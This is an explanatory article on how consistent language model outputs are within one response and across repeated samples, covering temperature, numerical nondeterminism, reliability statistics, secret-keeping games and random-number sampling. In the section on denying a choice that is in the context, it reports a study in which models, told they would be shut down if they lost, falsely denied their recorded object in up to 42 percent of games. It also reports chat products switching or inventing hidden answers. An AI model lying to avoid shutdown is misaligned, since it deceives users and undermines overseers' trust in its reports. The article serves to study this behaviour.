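# Consistency of language model outputs within a single response and across repeated samples

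## Two kinds of consistency and why neither implies the other

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. If it is given the same question as its input, or *prompt*, more than once, it may well produce different answers. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes the model defends a position in the second answer that it rejected in the first, and does so just as fluently. Research on the consistency of language models covers this kind of disagreement as well as disagreement within a single answer, as when a company history gives the founding year as 1911 on its first page and 1924 on its third.

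*Within-response coherence* is how much the parts of one response agree with each other, and *across-sample stability* is how much independent responses to the same input agree with each other. People tend to infer stability from coherence in a human witness. This is reasonable because someone who tells a coherent story probably remembers it and will tell it the same way again. The inference is much weaker for a language model because of how the model generates text.

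### Writing one token at a time

A model writes in *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it takes the text so far, called the *context*, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, software called the *decoder* picks one token, that token is added to the context, and the cycle repeats. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) write this step as cₙ₊₁ = cₙ ‖ oₙ, meaning that the next context is the current one followed by the chosen token oₙ.

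The text already in a response is part of the input for the rest of it. Suppose a model is unreliable about where some treaty was signed, and its first sentence happens to name Lyon. Because "Lyon" is now in the context, the fifth sentence is more likely to name Lyon too, and to include details that fit it. This requires no plan or stored belief, though it does not rule them out. A fresh sample starts from the prompt alone, so if its first sentence happens to name Lille, the rest will tend to fit Lille. Likewise, a model playing twenty questions may have no secret object written in its context, in which case its later answers only have to be consistent with the text of its earlier ones.

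Conditioning makes coherence possible without guaranteeing it. A model can contradict its own first paragraph, and models sometimes do.

How much chance enters at each step depends on a setting called *temperature*. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support system with four possible next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table shows their probabilities. Its last column is the sum of the squared probabilities in each row, which is the chance that two independent samples pick the same token.

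| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request | Two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

At temperature 1, two samples take the same step less than half the time, even though one option is three times as probable as the next. Each sample then continues from its own choice. One looks up the order and reports on it, while another escalates the case and explains why. A reader who saw only one transcript would find nothing wrong with it.

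The random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same *seed*. Two runs with the same seed, under otherwise identical conditions, will produce the same text. Their agreement is not evidence that outputs are stable across samples, because the second run only repeats the first run's draws.

### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

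The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it divides by T. Software usually treats that setting as an instruction to always take the highest-scoring token, which is called *greedy decoding*. In practice, the same prompt often still gives different text across runs, even though greedy decoding does not choose tokens at random.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines tested this for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times, so two texts picked at random would match word for word less than 8 percent of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

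These differences arise because computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the scores shift very slightly for reasons unrelated to the prompt. When the researchers replaced the relevant routines with ones whose order of addition does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. The new routines were slower, and a test job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the improved version of the researchers' software.

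A tiny shift matters only where two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top choice at 32,640 steps when a text ran alone and when it shared a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 steps, or 0.19 percent, and in every case the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing. But rare flips add up over a long text, because everything after a flip has a different context. When a model wrote out solutions to mathematics problems in the same study, 53.8 percent of the solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Fine-tuning the model to be more decisive reduced this to 38.1 percent but made it somewhat less accurate. Higher numerical precision removes most of the problem. The study found no flips with 32-bit numbers, and *Understanding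 and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also reports near-zero variance at 32 bits, across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size.

Changes in exact wording matter less than the figures suggest to someone who cares only about the answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on 256 mathematics problems at temperature zero, then changed only the software that computes *attention* (the operation by which a model combines information from different places in its context). The text changed on 55 percent of the problems, compared with under 1 percent when the same software ran again. Accuracy was 90.2 percent with one version and 92.6 percent with the other, a gap that Verma declines to read as a real difference in quality on so few problems.

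Temperature zero can also hide instability from researchers. Under greedy decoding, the support system in the table would look up the order practically every time and so appear perfectly stable, even though the model gives the other three options combined more than a third of the probability at temperature 1. Researchers also cannot always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature a user supplies.

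### Responses, conversations and reworded questions

A *response* is the text a model generates in one turn, and a *sample* is one output drawn from a model for a given input. Repeated samples are independent, meaning that none appears in another's context. A *conversation*, which some papers call a *session*, is a series of turns in which the model has the earlier turns in its context. It therefore works much more like one long response than like a set of samples. But the context also includes the other party's messages, which may lead the model to depart from its earlier statements, so *within-conversation coherence* needs to be measured separately.

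Researchers can also copy a conversation at some point and let the copies, called *forks*, continue separately. The forks share everything up to the split, so their continuations are repeated samples for one long input.

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, make a similar distinction between consistency within a conversation and consistency across conversations. They study models that play a *persona*, an assigned character, in this case a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. They point out that a simulated student may differ from one conversation to the next yet stay steady within each, or may start out consistently and then drift as the conversation goes on. They also warn that a model can play a character in exactly the same way every time and still misrepresent the people it is supposed to simulate.

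A third property, *robustness to rewording*, belongs in neither category. It is how far answers stay the same when the input changes in form but not in meaning. In *Consistency in Language Models*, a review of research since 2019, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) give the usual formal definition, called semantic consistency, as f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same. They distinguish studies that test a model with paraphrased prompts from studies that collect several outputs for one identical prompt. They caution that collecting several outputs at a high temperature may exaggerate the inconsistency, because it forces the decoder into tokens that the model would normally avoid.

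The effects of rewording and resampling are easy to confuse in practice. A model that always answers yes to "Is the policy fair?" and no to "Would you call the policy fair?" is perfectly stable across samples of either wording but not at all robust to rewording. Another model might answer yes or no with equal probability however the question is put. A researcher who takes one sample for each wording will find that this second model's answers differ half the time, and may blame the wording even though it had no effect. Only repeated samples of each wording can show how much the answers would have differed anyway.

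Novikova and colleagues found no commonly agreed definition of consistency. Authors coin their own, use a very broad one or leave the term undefined, and some of the definitions contradict each other. Their review reports two senses of "self-consistency", one for explanations that stay the same across similar inputs and one for agreement between a model's reasoning and its final answer. The word "within" is especially misleading. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measure "within-query variance", which is variation between separate attempts at one question and therefore concerns across-sample stability. When reading such a paper, it is safest to ignore the label and check what the model had in its context.

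### Agreement as a probability

The smallest case that can separate the two kinds of consistency is a response that answers the same question twice, once near the beginning and once near the end, where each answer is either A or B. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two answers in one response, and X₁′ and X₂′ the corresponding answers in an independent response to the same prompt. Then

within-response agreement = P(X₁ = X₂)

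across-sample agreement = the average of P(X₁ = X₁′) and P(X₂ = X₂′)

Five imaginary models cover the possibilities.

| How the model answers | Within-response agreement | Across-sample agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always A, then A again | 1 | 1 |
| A or B with probability 0.5, then the same again | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always A, then B | 0 | 1 |
| A or B with probability 0.5, then the other one | 0 | 0.5 |
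| A with probability 0.9, independently each time | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The model that flips a coin and then repeats the result never contradicts itself within a response, so anyone who reads only one response would think it has a settled view. The model that always writes A and then B contradicts itself the same way in every response. In the bottom row, two answers agree if both are A or both are B, so the probability of agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whether the answers come from one response or two.

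If a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them with probability p, two independent samples agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 0.5. Agreement within a response can fall to 0, because the second answer can depend on the first and always differ from it.

Across-sample agreement depends only on how often each answer occurs at each position, while within-response agreement depends on which answers occur together. If A and B are equally frequent at both positions, within-response agreement can be anything from 0 to 1. If A occurs 90 percent of the time at both positions, the two answers must match in at least 80 percent of responses, because each position has a different answer in only 10 percent of them. High across-sample agreement therefore guarantees high within-response agreement when both positions favor the same answer. It doesn't when they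 favor different answers, since a model that always writes A and then B has perfect across-sample agreement and no within-response agreement. A model whose two answers always match can still have the lowest possible across-sample agreement.

The effect of the context can be isolated by measuring how often the first answer from one response agrees with the second answer from a different response. For the coin-flipping model that repeats itself, these answers agree half the time, while answers within a single response always agree. The difference of 0.5 arises because the model can copy its earlier answer within a response. For the model in the bottom row, the agreement rate is 0.82 both within and across responses. Its responses are fairly coherent even though its later answers don't depend on its earlier ones.

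Real responses are messier, so someone has to decide what counts as agreement. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are different strings, but Queens is part of New York City, so the 1,000 texts about Feynman disagree on that point only if read very literally.

### The intraclass correlation and what its groups are

Many studies collect ratings on a scale instead of A or B, and a common statistic for these is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of language models as judges, describes it as the extent to which the total variance in the data is due to differences between groups rather than within them. In its simplest form,

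ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) MSW)

where k is the number of scores in each group. MSB, the mean square between groups, measures how far the group averages lie from the overall average. To compute it, square those distances, add them up, multiply by k and divide by the number of groups minus one. MSW, the mean square within groups, measures how far scores lie from the average of their own group: square those distances, add them up and divide by the number of scores minus the number of groups.

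Suppose a model fills in a questionnaire in three independent responses, each time rating four statements about talkativeness from 1 to 5. The ratings are (5, 5, 4, 5), (2, 1, 2, 2) and (4, 4, 5, 4). Their averages are 4.75, 1.75 and 4.25, and the overall average is 3.58. The mean square between responses (MSB) is 10.33 and the mean square within responses (MSW) is 0.25, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 10.08 / 11.08, or about 0.91.

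*Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) uses standard thresholds for the ICC, under which a value below 0.50 is poor and a value above 0.90 is excellent. The groups here are responses, so a high ICC means that each response is coherent but the responses disagree with each other. Each response gives much the same rating to all four statements, but two responses describe a talkative character and one describes a quiet one.

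The same twelve numbers could come from a different experiment, in which a researcher assigns the model three personas and collects four independent samples for each, with one rating per sample. The ICC is still 0.91, but the groups are now personas, so a high value means that each persona gets nearly the same score every time. The same ICC is therefore evidence of stability here, although it was evidence against stability in the questionnaire.

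A low ICC is also hard to interpret. If all three responses to the questionnaire had been (5, 5, 4, 5), the model would have been both coherent and perfectly stable, but MSB would be 0 and the ICC would be −0.25 / 0.75, or −0.33. The ICC is low in this case because it compares variation between responses with variation within them, and the responses do not differ.

Mustahsan and colleagues treat questions as the groups and an AI agent's repeated attempts as the scores. They report ICCs between 0.304 and 0.774, depending on the model, for GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, and between 0.50 and 0.71 for FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. A high ICC here suggests stability, but a low one could come from an erratic agent or from questions that are all about equally hard. This is a good reason to follow their advice and report the within-query variance alongside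 the ICC. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), in which language models score simulated counselling sessions, adds that an ICC over repeated runs describes the output of one system and should not be treated as agreement among independent raters.

Accuracy scores can also hide variation in the answers. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion, reports an ICC of 0.949, with test configurations as the groups and 20 random seeds as the replicates. Each score in that calculation is the accuracy over many answers. Two runs that each get 80 percent right have the same accuracy, even if they give different answers to as many as 40 percent of the questions.

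## Games in which the model must keep a secret

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a language model can answer the questions without ever choosing an object, because each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. If the questioner gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits all its answers. But if the questioner regenerates that response, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times.

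Within-conversation coherence is perfect in this example, and the instability appears only when someone draws a second sample from the same point.

Shanahan and colleagues extend the example from objects to characters. Early in a conversation, the text is compatible with many possible speakers, and each new sentence rules some of them out. They describe the model as maintaining a *superposition* of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far. They offer this picture as a vocabulary for describing behaviour and take no position on whether anything inside the model represents these characters. Regeneration could not support a stronger claim, since it only shows which outputs are possible.

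They gave no counts to support their argument. Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built a classroom version of the game for physics students and reports one case in detail, played with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. After the model had said that its object was man-made, the player asked whether it was relatively small, and repeated that question 16 times from the same history. The model answered yes 14 times and no twice. The original game, in which it had answered yes, ended with a lamp, while a game continued from one of the no answers ended with a car. "Small" is vague enough that a player with a fixed object might waver over it, so the 14–2 split alone is weak evidence that the model had no fixed object. The later answers are better evidence, because they described an object that had four wheels and carried people, which does not fit a lamp.

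### A number between one and ten

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used simple arithmetic to test whether a model was keeping a secret. They asked the model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After an acknowledgement that it had done so, they asked one question, such as whether the number was 4. They tested 17 models and ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers.

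Let X be the number that the model has fixed before the question arrives. X may differ from one conversation to the next. A truthful model says yes to a number only when that number is X, so

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(X = 1) + … + P(X = 10) = 1

Eleven of the 17 models scored below 0.05. Seven of those scored exactly 0, meaning they denied every number every time. A single conversation doesn't reveal this, because a model that really had chosen 4 would also say no to 7.

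Three models had sums close to 1: Llama 3.1 8B (0.980), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085), and Llama 3.1 405B (1.195). A model that has a number and answers truthfully must have a sum of 1, but a sum of 1 doesn't prove that it does. A model that has no number but says yes with probability 0.1 to any number it is asked about also has a sum of 1.

GPT-4o's score looks like an accident of this kind. With 200 conversations per number, 1.085 is within sampling error of 1, but a model with a number in mind would score about 1 on every range. When Huang and colleagues tried GPT-4o on other ranges, it scored 2.18 for the numbers 1 to 3, 0.92 for 1 to 7, 2.025 for 1 to 9 and 0.08 for 1 to 20. They did not repeat this check on the Llama models.

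A stricter test would be to fork the conversation ten times just after the acknowledgement and ask about a different number in each fork. If the model has a number, it answers yes in exactly one fork. The model that answers yes with probability 0.1 would give exactly one yes in only 39 percent of such sets, none in 35 percent, and two or more in the rest. The sum doesn't distinguish these models because it measures only the average number of yeses, which is 1 for both.

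### Staying consistent for 250 questions

The second game from Huang and colleagues takes place within one conversation. The model must think of an object and then answer up to 250 questions comparing its volume, length, weight, density or hardness with that of other things, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The trial fails once the answers rule out all 60 objects on the researchers' list. GPT-4o got through all 250 questions in 13.5 percent of 200 trials, and the smaller GPT-4o mini never did. On average, GPT-4o answered about 75 questions before a contradiction, and GPT-4o mini answered about 41.

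Huang and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the lack of a chosen object. A player who has chosen an object only has to check each question against it, however long the game has lasted, while a player who hasn't must find an answer compatible with everything said so far, which gets harder as the answers accumulate.

The paper's own control experiment weakens the explanation. GPT-4o passed only 21 percent of trials even when it was told what its object was at every step. When it was also given the correct rankings of the objects, it passed 27.5 percent and contradicted itself in the rest. Ordinary mistakes could account for much of this. If every mistake led to a contradiction, an error rate of about one question in 200 would produce a pass rate that low.

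Models do much better in games of normal length. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick a noun from a list of 80 to 100 and answer up to 20 questions about it. Gemini 2.0 Pro answered consistently in 95.5 percent of games, and Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in the same family, did so in 82.5 percent. This doesn't show that either model had a noun in mind, because the player that Shanahan and colleagues describe would also give consistent answers.

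The models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes in a long game, but whether it would have a secret depends instead on the information available to it when it answers.

### Hangman and the forking test

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) used forks to test for the secret directly. In Hangman, the host chooses a word, shows a blank for each letter and fills in the letters that the other player guesses correctly. The model was the host, and a simple program guessed. After four turns, the researchers forked the conversation. In one fork, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates were all compatible with the letters so far, and one of them was the word revealed in the first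 fork.

The forks end in different questions, so they aren't repeated samples for one identical input. Even so, a host with a word should confirm it and deny the other four. The researchers call that outcome *self-consistent* and sort the failures into four kinds:

- *Leakage*: the word appears in the conversation before anyone asks for it.
- *Over-confirmation*: the model confirms the revealed word and at least one other.
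- *State substitution*: the model denies the revealed word and confirms a different one.
- *All denial*: the model denies all five.

In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden illness, as it might for a medical student practising diagnosis. The researchers ran 50 games for each combination of task, model and type of memory, at temperature 0.3. The table gives the percentage of self-consistent games.

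| Task and what the model could see | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, conversation only | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman, plus all its earlier reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Hangman, plus a private note | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, conversation only | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Diagnosis, plus all its earlier reasoning | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |
| Diagnosis, plus a private note | 70 | 96 | 18 | 56 |

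The private note is a short text, usually under 100 tokens, that a separate step rewrites after each turn and that the player never sees. With this note, models that had almost always failed at Hangman mostly succeeded. With four existing memory systems, Hangman scores were between 0 and 14 percent. These systems store and retrieve material from the conversation, so they couldn't retrieve the secret word, which never appeared there.

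The results for diagnosis are more mixed. One of those four systems reached 50 percent with GPT-OSS 120B, but Qwen3 32B stayed below 20 percent even with a private note, so having a place to keep the secret evidently isn't always enough.

Without private memory, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B mostly denied every candidate. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words in Hangman. In the diagnosis task, it tended to deny everything, while Qwen3 32B often leaked the secret illness. The number of turns before the fork made little difference. When Baldelli and colleagues tried two, four, six and eight turns with GPT-OSS 120B, its Hangman score without private memory stayed between 8 and 18 percent.

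The researchers also tried the game on three commercial chat products in November 2025. Gemini 3 displayed a summary of its reasoning, which gave the secret word as GALAXY. The player saw six blanks and asked for an A. In the next turn, the summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini replied that there was no A, although GALAXY has two. The player had no way to notice the change, because six blanks and no A are consistent with a normal game. ChatGPT and Claude also played the game, but when asked directly, all three products acknowledged that the conversation did not contain a word.

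### What the impossibility proof establishes

Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no model restricted to the visible conversation can both leave its secret open there and answer consistently with a fixed secret. It runs as follows:

1. Let H be the conversation so far and x the player's next question. The model sees nothing else, so it draws its reply from a probability distribution π(reply | H, x).
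2. Suppose that two secrets still fit H. If the board shows three blanks followed by N, E and T, the word could be "planet" or "magnet".
3. Some question separates the two. If the player guesses P, the correct reply is yes for "planet" and no for "magnet".
4. A consistent host must therefore say yes with certainty if its word is "planet", and no with certainty if its word is "magnet".
5. H and x are the same in both cases, so π is the same too. One distribution can't give yes with certainty and also no with certainty.

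Adding randomness doesn't help, because the model would draw from the same distribution whichever word it was supposed to have.

These steps are sound if the host's word could be either one. However, the formal definition of consistency requires only that the replies match *some* fixed secret. A model that uses "planet" in every game meets this requirement, because it always says yes to P and no to M. Training has built the word into its weights, the numbers that define the network, so it doesn't have to remember anything. A player who doesn't know that the model always uses "planet" still can't rule out "magnet" from the board.

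This is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The steps do prove that a model restricted to the conversation can't be a correct host for every secret the conversation leaves open. The theorem would hold if it also required the host to draw a new secret for each game, independently of the text.

The host that always uses "planet" needs no memory within the conversation because its word is the same in every sample, but anyone who has played once knows the word. Real models show a weaker form of this stability. Baldelli and colleagues found that when models revealed their words, GPT-OSS 120B strongly favoured "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B strongly favoured "python". But a host also has to deny every other word, and GPT-OSS 120B without private memory played a self-consistent game only 12 percent of the time.

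In principle, a model could do better than use the same word in every conversation. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, point out that everything the network computes about earlier text depends only on that text and the weights. Chance enters only through the tokens the model writes. The model therefore couldn't retain a random choice it hadn't written down, but it could recompute a choice that depended only on the text. For example, it might derive a word from the exact phrasing of the opening messages and derive the same word again at each later turn. The word would then vary between conversations but stay the same in every fork of a conversation, which the proof doesn't rule out. The low Hangman scores suggest that these models don't do this reliably.

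Language models can represent a concept while writing about something else. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* describes an experiment in which the model repeated a sentence unrelated to a given concept. Its internal representation of the concept was stronger when it was told to think about the concept than when it was told not to. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* reports above-baseline representations in every model tested, across three families and with as few as 270 million parameters. However, the prompt supplied the concept in the Gemma experiment, whereas a model hosting Hangman has to choose its own word and stick to it.

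### Keeping the reasoning between turns

Many models write private reasoning before they reply. If the software discards this text at the end of the turn, as it did in the conversation-only tests, the model loses any secret word it wrote there. If the software keeps the text, the model samples its reply from π(reply | H, M, x), where M is the private text. The last step of the proof then fails, because M differs between a host that wrote "planet" and one that wrote "magnet".

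The theorem is therefore about how software connects a model to its users, and that software is changing. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default and that OpenAI lets developers carry it forward. Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes its secret in it. Saved reasoning also takes up a lot of context, about ten times as much as a short note in the Hangman study.

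A model can also reach a correct result by reasoning, without having chosen anything earlier. In a third experiment, Huang and colleagues adapted a magic trick in which someone thinks of four numbers, duplicates them, moves them around, sets one aside and discards the rest until one remains, which always matches the one set aside. Each model had to name both numbers at the end. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, named matching numbers in all 150 trials, although its sum in the number game was only 0.640. The trick works with any four numbers, so a model can pick them at the final question and work through the whole trick in one response.

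### A consistent host with no number

Kocakir and Ugurdag studied bulls and cows, a game in which the host chooses a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many others are in the number but in the wrong place. There are only 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can list all those that still fit after each answer.

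They simulated a host that has no fixed secret number. At every turn, it picks at random one of the numbers that still fit and scores the guess as if that were the secret. It never contradicts itself, and its games have exactly the same probability distribution as those of an honest host that chose a number at random. Both kinds of game lasted 5.92 guesses on average. This host is a numerical version of Shanahan and colleagues' twenty-questions player, and checking finished games cannot distinguish it from an honest host. Regenerating an answer from the same point can, because different draws will often imply different numbers. Another simulated host always gave the answer that left the most numbers possible. It never contradicted itself either, and its games lasted 8.37 guesses on average.

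ChatGPT Voice did much worse than these simulated hosts. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five spoken games with it in Turkish on November 26, 2026. In every game, it said that it had picked a number, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility. When the researchers guessed that number, it said that just two digits were in the right place. The researchers asked for the number at the end of each game. In four games, ChatGPT named a number that contradicted at least four of its own answers, and in the other it said that it had forgotten. Kocakir and Ugurdag conclude that it made up the four numbers when asked.

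That is probably right, but five games from one account on one day are weak evidence. The researchers note that language models also find it difficult to score guesses, so a host that had a number but scored badly could contradict itself in similar ways. Forking the conversation would help separate the two explanations, since a host with a number should name the same one in every fork. The researchers suggest adding such a test to a larger study. For now, the case against a hidden number rests mostly on how chat systems work, and there is no public documentation of whether the voice product retains its reasoning between turns.

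The proposed remedy is to have ordinary software keep the secret instead of the model. The software draws the number, scores the guesses and, before the first guess, publishes a *hash*, which is a fingerprint computed from the number and random data. The random data prevents the player from working backwards from the hash to the number. At the end, the player can check that the revealed number matches the hash.

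### Denying a choice that is in the context

Forks can also reveal problems when the model does have a secret. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, March 2026) used them to look for deception in twenty questions. The model chose an object from a list of three to five, such as apple, banana, orange and pear. After some questions, the researchers made one fork for each object that was still possible and asked in each fork whether that object was the chosen one. They call the forks parallel worlds, and they counted a game as deceptive if the model said no in all of them.

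The important difference from Hangman is that the instructions required the model to write its selected object in a labelled field at every turn, and the conversation history kept it. Because the choice was in the context, a missing secret can't explain a denial in every fork.

The researchers ran the games at temperature zero, with every possible ordering of the objects in the list, and varied the stakes. With no stakes, none of the three models ever denied every object. When the researchers told the models that they would lose if they said yes to the right object, no model denied every object in more than 1.28 percent of games. When they added that a model would be shut down if it lost, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied every object in 26.72 percent of games and Qwen3 235B in 42 percent, while GPT-4o still never did.

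Whether this counts as deception depends on how much intent the word implies, and Marioriyad and colleagues define deception by behaviour alone. The models might also have changed their selection between forks, which would not be visible from the yes-or-no answers alone. Still, the threat clearly changed the answers, because the rise from 0 to 42 percent is far too large to come from the small numerical effects that can alter text at temperature zero.

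GPT-OSS 20B also denied every candidate word in many Hangman games, without any threat and with no secret word in its context. A model that denies every candidate may therefore have nothing to confirm, or it may be denying something it has written. Researchers need to know what was in the context before interpreting these denials.

### Why traits may behave differently

In these games, the prompt doesn't name a secret word, training makes some words more likely without fixing one, and the conversation never records a choice. A model's statement that it has thought of a word is therefore poor evidence that it has, and it may choose its answer only when it has to reveal it. The same could apply to any unwritten detail a model has to make up, such as a fictional character's childhood or the lowest price a simulated seller would accept.

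Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a model's character is similarly uncommitted. Their argument is about base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained further with reinforcement learning. They say it is unclear how far the argument applies after that training. A trait can be stable for the same reason that a host can always use "planet" as its secret word. If training has put the trait into the weights, every new conversation starts with it, and the model needs no memory of earlier conversations.

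There is some evidence that training does this. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, describes default dispositions that persist under every persona a model plays. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Qwen3 32B consistently identified itself as an AI assistant by default, though altering its internal activity often made it identify as human instead. The depth of training also seems to matter. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested models playing historical figures who held beliefs now known to be false. When challenged, Llama 3.3 70B defended those beliefs 62 percent of the time after intensive character training, compared with 14 percent after lighter fine-tuning.

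Finding out whether a particular trait is settled takes experiments, and regenerating the model's answers is a good first one. Shanahan and colleagues expect invented answers to vary widely in meaning across regenerations, and answers encoded in the model's weights to vary little, even when they are false. In their example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup should name France as the champion every time, because that is the answer in its training data.

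## Random numbers drawn in one response and in separate calls

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that when GPT-4o was asked for a random whole number from 1 to 10 in 200 separate calls, it answered 7 in 97 percent of them. For 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78 percent. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. This is less variation than Shanahan and colleagues' view of invented answers would suggest. They expect such answers to vary widely, and random numbers would then vary most of all, since there is no fact for the model to recall.

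When models pick a random number in separate calls, their answers vary very little, which is a mistake because random draws should vary. Models often do better if they write all the numbers in one response, where they can see which ones they have already used.

### A thousand numbers, requested two ways

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions. The simpler ones included a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and a biased coin with a 70 percent chance of giving 1. For each distribution, each model produced 1,000 values as a list in one response and another 1,000 in separate calls, at temperature 1.

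For distributions with separate outcomes, such as the coin, the researchers used the *chi-square test*. It compares the observed count O of each outcome with the expected count E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

A thousand flips of the coin should give about 700 ones. A model that gives 730 ones gets a score of 4.3 and passes, because the limit for two outcomes is 6.6. A model that gives 800 ones gets a score of 47.6 and fails.

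For continuous distributions, they used the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. It compares the share of the model's values at or below each number with the same share for 1,000 reference values from standard software. The model fails if the largest gap between the two shares exceeds about 7 percentage points. With either test, a true random generator would fail about 1 percent of the time.

| Model | Distributions passed as a list (of 15) | Passed in separate calls (of 15) |
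|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-OSS 120B | 2 each | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 3 27B | 1 each | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3 32B, Mistral Small 3.2, Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

The median pass rate for lists was 7 percent, and the best was 40 percent. In separate calls, ten of the 11 models failed every test, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the biased coin. On that coin, six of the other models were about as far from the target as a model that always answers 1.

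A model can fail a test on 1,000 values because of a fairly small bias, so the size of the error matters too. Zhao and colleagues measured it with the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the values would have to move to match the target distribution. For the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a model that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. GPT-4o scored 0.02 when it listed the values in one response and 0.16 when it gave them in separate calls, so its separate answers were far from uniform.

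Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's two leading tokens could differ in score by more than 14, even when the prompt asked for a random choice. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

### Why a list can balance itself

Suppose a model answers 7 in 80 percent of separate calls and divides the rest evenly among the other numbers from 1 to 10. Ten calls will produce about eight 7s, and 1,000 calls will produce about 800. The typical sampling error in the share of 7s falls from 13 percentage points to 1.3, but the share settles at 80 percent when it should be 10. Zhao and colleagues express this as

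error after N calls = Δ + a term that shrinks like 1/√N

where Δ is the distance between the model's own distribution and the one requested. More calls cannot reduce Δ.

Suppose the same model writes ten numbers in one response. It will probably start with 7 again, but the 7 is then in its context, so it can choose a different number next. It might write 7, 3, 9, 1, 5, 10, 2, 8, 4, 6. Each number appears once in this list, even though the model is still most likely to pick 7 in a separate call. Two separate calls would give the same number 64 percent of the time.

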